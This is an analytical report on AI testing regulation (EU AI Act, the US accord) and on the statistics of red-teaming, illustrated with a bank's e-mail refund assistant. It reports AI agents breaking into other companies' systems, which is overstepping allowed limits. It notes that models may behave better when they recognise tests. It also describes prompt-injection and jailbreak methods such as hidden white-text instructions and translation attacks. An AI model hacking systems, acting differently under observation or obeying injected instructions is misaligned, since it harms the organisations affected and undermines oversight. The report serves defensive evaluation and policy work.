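The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these samples to check the scoring, but five are too few for a thorough check. If the developer had wrongly scored a tenth of the outputs, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five samples were scored correctly. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so when a result is important.

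### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

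A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus has delayed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products start in August 2028. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models went ahead as planned.

The refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, because the AI Act's list for banking mainly covers assessing people's creditworthiness. Since August, the assistant has had to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. But the Act probably doesn't require anyone to test whether a customer can trick the assistant into paying refunds. Any such duty would have to come from another law, such as DORA, which requires yearly tests.

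The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 people to check the developers' work just before enforcement of the EU AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that size can examine a few models closely, but it will have to rely mainly on developers' reports for the rest.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while operating outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

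### Computing power as the trigger

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk, and so should be tested for it, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion.

For many language models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A parameter is an adjustable number in the model, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 2.4 × 10^25. That total would be above the EU threshold but below the one that American rules have used.

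| Rule | Training operations | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk, including the duty of adversarial testing |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | More than 10^26 | Developers must publish information about the model, and large developers must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | More than 10^26 | Developers had to report red-teaming results to the government |

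Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Outsiders can also estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But the trigger is useful only if the models with the most dangerous abilities also took the most computing power to train.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. They included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) attributes the statement to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes training after the first, most general stage.

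This is a serious problem for the 10^26 threshold, because a rule that starts there can miss models that were among the best in the world at release, though it may still cover the very largest. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. backslashN mainly worries about proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, since developers may soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to attract attention.

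The statement doesn't show that the EU threshold is too high, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be below California's threshold but at five times the EU's. However, the EU's threshold could soon miss such a model too. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, an equally capable model would need about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 0.6 × 10^25 after two. The model trained after two years would be just as dangerous, but the Act would no longer presume that it had systemic risk.

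A count of training operations also excludes the computing power a model uses when it answers. Bengio and colleagues describe how models improve at difficult tasks when they can use more computing power to work through intermediate steps. A model could therefore stay below the training threshold and become more dangerous when a customer pays for longer reasoning.

### What could replace it?

One candidate measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If a company found a more efficient way to train, the loss would reflect the improvement even though the number of training operations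 hadn't risen.

But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A model could become much better at hacking during that stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Loss may help decide when to slow development, but on its own it would be a poor way to decide which models need security tests.

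Regulators could instead look directly at what models can do. They would have to test a model to find out whether it needs the full tests, but this first test could be short. The Code already lets some new models skip outside evaluation based on a comparison with older ones. The Commission could use a similar comparison to add duties, requiring the full tests for any model that roughly matches one already presumed to have systemic risk.

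The Commission should choose and run the short tests itself, because a developer that wanted to avoid the duty could use weak prompts or switch off the model's tools. The Commission wouldn't need a new law, because the Act already lets it designate models below the 10^25 threshold using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It would make sense to keep the threshold too, since it takes almost no effort to apply and identifies large models before anyone has tested them.

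Another gap is that companies use some models internally long before they sell them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one scored well above the company's best released model. The EU rules partly cover this gap, because developers who sign the Code must run lighter tests throughout development, though they decide when those tests are due.

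### The voluntary accord in the United States

The US government has a voluntary agreement with the leading AI developers, which President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The companies also agreed to work to prevent their AI from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

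The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

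| Question | EU AI Act and Code | US accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the duty to test? | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | The company's decision to sign |
| Which method does the rule name? | Adversarial testing, plus methods the developer chooses | An independent audit |
| How much testing is due? | Enough for the risk, with 20 business days as a guide | No date for the auditors to finish |
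| Who tests? | The developer and, normally, outside evaluators | An internal team and an auditor hired by the company |
| What counts as passing? | Risk levels the developer defines, with a safety margin | The company's own minimum standards |
| Who checks? | The AI Office | A committee of the company's board |

A company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. An auditor could also confirm that the controls exist and that staff follow them without attacking a model.

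The accord's main advantage is speed. It went from signature to its first deadlines in about three months, whereas the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for models until two years after the Act entered into force in August 2024. The accord could be quite useful even without legal force if the auditors publish what they tested and found, but outsiders will have little reason to trust it if the auditors report only to the companies.

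### Which results carry over to the refund assistant?

Even if the developer of the assistant's model has done everything in the Code, the bank can rely on only some of the results. It has to redo any test whose outcome depends on the bank's customers, its instructions to the assistant or the tools it has connected.

| The developer's test | Does the result carry over? | What the bank still has to test |
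| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with making weapons | Mostly, if the bank uses the same model and safeguards | Usually nothing |
| Accuracy on general questions | Only as a way to shortlist models | Replies to the bank's own customers' e-mails |
| Quality in different languages | Partly, as a warning about weak languages | Error rates for the bank's second-language customers |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Partly, as a way to compare models | Attacks on the assistant with its inbox, account access and refund function |
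| Filters that block dangerous requests | Only if the bank uses the same filters and settings | Whether the filters are on, and whether they block honest customers |
| No test by the developer | Nothing to carry over | The 50-euro ceiling and the limits on account access |

The row on hidden instructions is the most likely to mislead the bank. The Code covers models rather than finished systems, although developers must consider the software that customers can be expected to build around a model. A developer might therefore test an invented e-mail assistant that can make payments, but would not know that this bank's assistant applies the refund ceiling to each e-mail separately.

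The developer's tests under the Act may not have covered such tricks. The Code's four named risks are about large-scale harm, and a few improper refunds would not be a systemic risk. The developer could spend months checking whether criminals can use its model to attack a power station without ever testing it on an e-mail with instructions hidden in white text. Many developers test for hidden instructions anyway.

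If the bank built the assistant itself, it can ask the model's developer for documentation. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign the transparency chapter must normally provide it within 14 days. If the documentation doesn't meet the Act's requirements, the bank can complain to the AI Office through a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. If the bank bought the assistant as a finished product, the supplier would have to make these requests, so the bank should ask it for the answers. The bank may still not see the most useful test results, because the full risk report goes to the AI Office.

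The division changes if the bank trains the model further on its own e-mails. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. The bank would use far less, so it wouldn't take on the developer's legal duties. But even a little extra training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the bank should no longer assume that the developer's safety results apply. It would need to rerun its own tests of the assistant, and either rerun the tests of refusals and filters or ask the developer to do so.

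## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the bank's testers send 299 attack e-mails to a copy of the refund assistant and get no improper refunds. The bank can calculate how often attacks like these might still succeed, but it can't conclude that the assistant is secure.

### The 3/n rule

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attacks are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, the probability that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 299, that is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

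So if the true success rate were 1% or higher, the bank would see a clean result less than one time in twenty. This is what "95% confidence that the rate is below 1%" means. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test.

Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the general rule is p ≈ 3/n. By the same rule, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, since 3 divided by 275 million miles is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The bank would need about 300,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000.

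The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If these count as 129 independent trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 2.3%, so the result is compatible with attackers succeeding in about one scenario in 43.

### Six thousand e-mails and no leak

In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes a public test of an agent much like the refund assistant. The agent could read e-mail and had instructions to keep one file secret. In three days, 1,600 people sent it 4,000 e-mails, and none of them got the secret. Willison reports a total of 6,000 attempts by June, still with no leak. By the 3/n rule, the success rate would be below 1 in 2,000.

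But the attempts weren't independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks the agent started skipping e-mails that resembled earlier ones, and around the 500th it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Most of the later e-mails therefore tested an agent that was already on alert, whereas a criminal's e-mail to the bank would arrive among ordinary complaints about fees. Most people sent one-off messages, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 e-mails with the agent would be more dangerous.

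The bound also applies only to the kind of attack and setting tested. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, the model the agent ran on, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives a bound of 1.5%. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### How far a clean result should change your mind

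*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the value of a clean result with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that an unsafe system would produce the clean result, divided by the probability that an acceptable one would. If the ratio is 1, the result is worthless as evidence. If it is near 0, the result is strong evidence that the system is acceptable.

Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model gives them to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the unsafe model has a 0.5% chance of a clean result and the acceptable model has a 7.4% chance, a ratio of about 0.07. Someone who started with even odds should think, after a clean result, that there is about a 7% chance the model is unsafe.

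If both rates are ten times lower, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%, and the ratio is 0.77. The same person should move only from 50% to about 44%, so the test was hardly worth running.

| Rate of harm if unsafe | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower | Chance that 520 trials come out clean anyway | Clean trials needed to halve the odds that the system is unsafe |
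| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 138,629 |

The last column assumes that an acceptable system causes harm half as often as an unsafe one. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds that a system is unsafe for any harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for such harms, people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

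The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and on cost alone it looks too low for simple attacks. The 6,000 e-mails in the public test cost about $500 in model fees, so 300,000 would cost about $25,000, which a large bank could afford. It is much harder to find 300,000 attacks that differ enough to count as separate trials. Test writers usually produce many prompts from each template, and the model tends to respond similarly to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

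Scoring gets harder too. If an AI judge wrongly flags one reply in a thousand, staff would have to read about 300 false alarms. If it misses half of the successful attacks, the true upper bound is about twice the bank's estimate.

Kaur applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough for a clean result to support a harm rate below 1%, but none is large enough to support one below 0.1%. They are even less useful for comparing models. If one model had a harm rate of 1% and another had a rate of 0.5%, the largest suite would detect the difference about 59% of the time and the smallest about 15%.

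This audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite, so it is a limited assessment of the suites themselves. One of the eight measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. But the conclusion about size holds for any test with that many prompts, and developers can easily act on it. After 520 prompts with no harmful outputs, they can report a rate "below 0.6%, with 95% confidence" instead of "no harmful outputs".

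Kaur claims that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence of a model's safety than a test with one. With 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times on average, and one with a 0.5% rate would fail between two and three times. A single failure is therefore also evidence in the model's favour, though weaker than no failures. This reasoning works for harms that people will tolerate occasionally, but it wouldn't reassure a bank whose assistant had just sent someone's account details to a stranger.

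### Would the testers have found anything?

Failed attacks are informative only if the testers would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system and probably not against an acceptable one. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If a red-teaming exercise breaches 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure to breach is 0.11 times as likely (0.1 ÷ 0.9) with an unsafe system as with an acceptable one. Someone who began at even odds would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to match that, if an unsafe system responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000.

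In the second example, the exercise breaches 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones. If it fails to breach a system, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or 0.67, so the chance that the system is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%. Even five failed exercises of this kind, each starting from scratch, would be slightly weaker evidence than one failed attempt by the testers in the first example.

An exercise could have this problem if its definition of success is too loose. Testers who counted every rude reply from the refund assistant as a breach would find breaches in almost any assistant, including one that never loses money. They could advertise a 90% success rate without showing the bank that they can distinguish a dangerous assistant from a decent one.

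To estimate how often its testers breach unsafe systems, the bank could switch off an important safeguard in a copy of the assistant, without telling the testers, and see whether they get through. This is called a positive control. If they miss the weakness, their failure to breach the real assistant is little evidence that it is safe. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers breach them.

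It is harder to estimate how often testers breach acceptable systems, because somebody first has to know that a system is acceptable. A deliberately high guess at least avoids overstating the evidence from a clean result. The real model may also recognise tests and behave better in them, in which case testers who breach the control may fail against the real model even if it is just as dangerous.

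What counts as one trial also matters. An expert who sends a hundred e-mails, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one campaign rather than a hundred independent trials. Repeating the trial means starting again with different testers who haven't seen the first team's notes. A bank that put 100 into the 3/n rule after one campaign would get an upper limit on the attack success rate far lower than its evidence supports.

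### The attacker can try again

An attacker needs only one success. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. With 139 attempts, it would exceed 50%.

Real attempts don't follow this formula. In CAISI's hijacking experiment, average success across five harmful tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, the probability of failing all 25 would be 0.43^25, less than one in a billion, and the success rate would have reached almost 100%.

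The formula fails because an average can combine very different success rates. Suppose attacks had succeeded 71% of the time on four of the five tasks and never on the fifth. The average would be 57%. After 25 attempts at each task, attacks on the first four would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, but the fifth would still be at zero, so the average would be 80%. CAISI's actual rates varied more than this, but repetition still helps only where an attack sometimes works.

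Newer models show the same pattern in figures from Schneier, The Decoder and VentureBeat.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

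So 39% doesn't predict an attacker's chance of success over a hundred attempts on Opus 4.5. An attacker who keeps sending similar e-mails would probably have a lower chance, and one who learns from each failure could have a much higher one.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 attempts at each harmful request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Instead of using a single success rate, the method estimates how much the rate varies between requests. Its predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

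In Feng and colleagues' model, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbreached targets by roughly the same factor. For Opus 4.5 in the table, that share was 66.4% after 10 attempts and 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. If the pattern continued, about 21% would remain unbreached after 1,000 attempts. This is a rough extrapolation, because they tested requests for harmful text rather than attacks on agents, and some targets may be impossible to breach.

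They also found that the attack most likely to succeed on one attempt isn't always the most likely to succeed over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to a request was less successful than a more sophisticated one at first, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. A bank that ranks threats by how often they succeed on a single attempt could prepare for the wrong one.

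### When can two success rates be compared?

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four published success rates for a single attack. In a browser test, Anthropic measured 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, in addition to the 0.5% and 4.7% above. These rates are consistent with each other because they measure different things.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many comparisons between such rates are meaningless. They say a comparison is fair only if the rates measure the same thing and the way of judging success is accurate enough for both.

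Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a study that reported 89% success for its own method of attack and 31% for a rival method. The study's method counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the rival got only one response per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They compare this to judging one drug by how many patients survive two years and another by how many survive three.

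They also repeated plain requests, with no tricks, 50 times each. On Llama 2, an older model, with its randomness turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 sophisticated attack methods scored 88% on the same model. The two studies judged success differently, so the comparison is rough, but it raises doubts about how much the sophisticated methods add.

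The method of judging success can distort the results just as badly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when every reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when an AI judge looked for specific and convincing answers. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

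In this case the low figure is clearly closer to the truth, but the researchers had no independent human labels to show which judge was more accurate overall. They also changed the number of attempts and searches for two other attacks, and the one that had led by 32 percentage points then trailed by 50.

A judge that is equally accurate for two systems can still produce a misleading comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each system, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. But it makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. A buyer would probably choose the second system because of that difference.

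A fair comparison of two models for the refund assistant therefore takes more than the same testers, tools and time. The bank should also fix these things in advance:

- the threat model and the list of forbidden outcomes
- the customer e-mails that accompany the attacks
- the number of attempts at each outcome, and whether one success is enough
- the way of judging success, with its errors checked separately for each model

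### One breach proves a weakness, but failures don't prove safety

If the bank can reproduce a breach, it has proof of a weakness despite these problems with rates, whether the tester needed three attempts or three thousand. The breach doesn't show how often attackers would succeed, but the bank can start a repair without knowing that.

No number of failed attacks can prove that a system is secure. However many trials are run, a low enough success rate would almost certainly produce a clean result. If a hundred thousand attack e-mails failed, there could still be an attack that works once in a million attempts, or one that works every time but that nobody has thought of yet. The 3/n rule covers only the first possibility, because it assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

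### Other evidence about rare, severe harms

For the refund assistant, the best additional evidence is about the controls around the model. If the payments system caps the assistant's payouts at a total of 1,000 euros a day, the bank can't lose more than that each day, so it doesn't need to know whether an attack works once in a thousand attempts or once in a million. The cap is a few lines of ordinary software, so engineers can read the code and test amounts just below and above the limit, which they can't do with a language model. The bank still needs a penetration test to check that attackers can't get around the cap.

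A clean result counts all failed attacks the same, but some may have come close to succeeding, and those near misses are also evidence. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, even if it produced none in the test. They then use the ten highest estimates to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. From tests of up to 1,000 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they made forecasts for sets of as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

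This forecast would be useful to a developer whose model answers millions of similar questions a day. It is less useful against criminals, because Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. For example, a forecast based on e-mails with white text is of little use for predicting how the model will handle a trick that arrives in an attached invoice.

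Some harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, can't be reversed like a payment or limited by anything like a refund cap. Developers can run uplift studies, examine the model's internal workings, or ask specialists to estimate the risk. Kaur suggests working out how much each of these methods can prove, as the paper does for benchmarks, but leaves that to later research. Until then, developers can add safeguards when their tests can't rule out serious harm, as several did in 2025, instead of waiting for proof that the model is dangerous.

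## How to write and check a testing requirement

The bank couldn't copy a testing requirement for its refund assistant from any of the seven cases, because each leaves at least one of the six questions unanswered.

| Case | What triggers the duty? | Which method? | How much testing? | Who tests? | What counts as passing? | Who checks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal agencies | A high-impact use, as the agency classifies it | The agency chooses | In proportion to the risk | The agency, sometimes through the vendor | The agency decides | The agency; OMB can ask for records |
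| Medical devices (US) | An application to sell, or a major change | Depends on the device; four kinds of security test recommended | Enough to support the application | The company, sometimes a third party | Reasonable assurance, sometimes with numbers | FDA, before sale |
| Automated vehicles (UN rules) | Bringing a driving system to market | Several kinds of test plus an audit | Enough for the safety case | The maker; the assessor can run its own tests | As safe as a competent and careful driver | An approval authority or other assessor |
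| Hiring tools (New York City) | A tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement | One fixed calculation | One audit a year | An independent auditor | No pass mark | A city agency, mostly after complaints |
| Large EU banks | A notice from the authority | Threat-led penetration testing | At least 12 weeks of attack, normally every three years | Testers who meet set criteria | No pass mark | The authority, throughout the test |
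| AI agents | No general duty | The developer or operator chooses | No minimum | The developer, contractors or the public | The developer or operator decides | Usually nobody outside |
| General-purpose models (EU) | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation | Adversarial testing, plus methods the developer chooses | 20 business days as a guide | The developer and, normally, outsiders | Risk levels the developer sets | The AI Office |

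Only New York and the EU's banking rules name one method precisely, and neither sets a pass mark. Numerical pass marks are rare, though FDA sets them for some devices and an older UN rule uses a formula to set one for when another car cuts in. In both cases the system has a narrow job, and testers can compare what it does with a right answer. The bank could check refunds this way, but not whether a reply to an upset customer was tactful.

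The cases differ most in who reviews the evidence. FDA can keep a device off the market if the evidence doesn't satisfy it, and the authorities that approve vehicles can do the same. A precise method makes evidence easier to check, but someone still has to check it. New York has the most exact method of these cases, yet the agency there overlooked most of the problems in the audits it reviewed.

It also matters who decides whether the duty applies. A large EU bank gets a notice that it does, so the bank can't quietly conclude that it is exempt. Federal agencies and New York employers classify their own tools, and most of the arguments about those two rules have been over which tools they cover.

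### When is a test method necessary?

A rule that names testing methods needs a way to choose them. One workable principle is to require a method when it can catch a failure that every cheaper test would miss and that would change the decision to deploy.

The bank wouldn't launch an assistant that paid anyone who e-mailed it instructions in white text. A benchmark of customer-service questions, a test on last year's e-mails and a scan of the mail server would all miss this problem, so the bank needs red-teaming. A field trial might show that some customers find the replies stiff. The bank would then rewrite the replies but still launch the assistant, so the trial is useful but not necessary.

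The international standards bodies ISO and IEC take a similar approach in their overview of AI testing, using a system's risks to identify suitable ways to test it (ISO/IEC, 2025). The necessity principle adds cost as a criterion, which matters because almost every method is suitable for something.

Under this principle, an operator who intends to launch whatever happens could argue that no test is necessary, because no failure would change the decision. Someone other than the operator therefore has to say which failures are unacceptable, especially when those failures would harm other people. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that, before anyone designs the system, the people involved state what it must never do.

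The cheapest test also counts as necessary too easily, because there is no cheaper test to compare it with and it only has to catch one serious failure. Going back over the finished list and removing any test that only catches failures another required test would also catch fixes this. A general benchmark is usually removed at this stage, because the bank has to test the assistant on its own customers' e-mails anyway.

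A harder problem is that nobody can list failures they haven't thought of, but experience with similar systems helps. In CAISI's hijacking experiment, new attacks did far better than stored ones. That is a good reason to red-team any agent that reads strangers' messages, even if nobody can name the attack that will work. For a new kind of system without such a record, some open-ended testing is sensible, even though the principle can't strictly justify it.

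Some necessary tests are impossible to run before launch, such as driving a first driverless car 275 million miles. In that case the operator has to start small, watch closely and expand as the evidence grows.

In December 2026, an automated attack on a network cost $168. The same attack would previously have taken skilled people weeks. As red-teaming gets cheaper, it may catch failures for less than the tests that now come before it.

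### Six uses compared

The principle gives a simpler rule for red-teaming. A system needs it when an adversary can reach the system and the system can do damage or leak secrets. The adversary doesn't need a login. For example, a job applicant can reach a hiring program through a résumé, and a stranger can reach a coding agent through a comment in public code.

The marks in the table below are judgements about six particular uses:

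- a screening tool that lets one radiologist read most mammograms alone
- a program that scores résumés and largely decides who gets an interview
- a taxi with nobody at the wheel
- a search tool that finds passages in a company's staff handbooks, which contain no secrets and which only a few employees can edit
- the refund assistant
- a coding agent that reads public code, runs commands and can use the company's passwords

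| Method | Cancer screening | Hiring | Driving | Internal search | Refund assistant | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Useful | Unneeded | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Validation on local data | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Comparison across groups | Required | Required | Required | Unneeded | Required | Unneeded |
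| Simulation | Unneeded | Unneeded | Required | Unneeded | Useful | Useful |
| Penetration test | Required | Required | Required | Useful | Required | Required |
| Red-teaming | Useful | Required | Required | Unneeded | Required | Required |
| Field trial | Required | Required | Required | Unneeded | Useful | Useful |
| Monitoring in use | Required | Required | Required | Useful | Required | Required |

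The search tool needs only one test, which could be fifty real questions from employees, with a colleague checking the answers. If the company adds personnel files, the tool also needs red-teaming, because an employee who wants to know a colleague's salary is then an adversary with access. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts overlook risks from insiders, so companies could easily miss this change.

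Red-teaming is useful but not required for the screening tool, even though a missed cancer is far worse than a lost 50 euros. Someone who wants to alter a mammogram normally has to get into the hospital's network first, and a penetration test checks for ways in. If patients could upload their own images, red-teaming would be required.

Even without attackers, the hiring program needs a field trial, because old records can't show whether it rejects good candidates. The employer has to interview some of the people the program rejected, perhaps twenty chosen at random. A firm that hires five people a year would learn very little from this, so its supplier would have to combine results from several customers.

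A required test can also be inexpensive. Red-teaming the hiring program could begin with one day of submitting doctored résumés. For the taxi, however, testers would need to put altered signs and misleading objects in front of real cameras on a closed track.

### Why 299 clean trials aren't enough

Suppose a large bank's refund assistant receives 200 hostile e-mails a day, an invented but plausible number. After 299 clean trials, the bank can say with 95% confidence that attacks like these succeed less than 1% of the time. But a 1% rate would mean about two breaches a day, or 730 a year. The bank could survive losing 36,500 euros a year if each breach were a 50-euro refund, but it would have to shut the assistant down if each one sent a customer's details to a stranger.

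More trials help, but not enough. To show that it would have no more than about one breach a year, the bank would need to show that fewer than 1 in 73,000 attacks succeed. That would take about 219,000 trials without a successful attack, and the bank would struggle to find that many different attacks.

The requirement therefore has to limit what the assistant can do as well as test how it behaves.

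### A draft requirement for the refund assistant

All the numbers in this draft are illustrative.

| Part | Draft text |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The bank must complete these tests before the assistant answers a real customer, and repeat them after the changes listed under "Retests". |
| Limits | The payments system must block any refund that matches no disputed fee, takes one customer above 50 euros in 30 days, or takes the assistant's total above 1,000 euros in a day. The assistant may open only the account of the customer it is answering, reply only to the address on file, and link only to the bank's own website. |
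| Threat model | The attacker is an outsider or a customer who can send any number of e-mails and attachments, forge a sender's address and read replies sent to their own address. The attacker can't see the assistant's instructions or change the bank's records. |
| Forbidden outcomes | The assistant refunds a fee that the bank was right to charge, reveals one customer's details to another person, or sends a customer a link that the attacker supplied. |
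| Access | Testers get a full copy of the assistant with dummy customers, and can see its instructions and tool calls while they develop attacks. They then repeat the successful attacks with only an outsider's view. They test with the limits on and off. |
| Number of trials | Two separate teams each attack for ten working days. An automated attacker then makes 3,000 attempts at each forbidden outcome, using at least 300 different ideas. |
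| Testers | Nobody who built, sold or manages the assistant may test it. At least one team must come from outside the bank, and each must include someone who has attacked AI agents before. Each team must also find a weakness that the supervisor chose and the bank planted in another copy. |
| Pass mark | With the limits on, no attack may get past a limit, reveal another customer's details or deliver an attacker's link. At most 3 of the 3,000 automated attempts at an improper refund may succeed. |
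| Ordinary work | Experienced staff check the replies to 1,000 of last year's e-mails. At most 5% may be wrong, both overall and for second-language writers. |
| Retests | After a new model, a new tool or a higher refund limit, the bank repeats everything. After a change to the instructions or filters, it repeats the automated attacks and the ordinary work. One team attacks again every six months in any case. |
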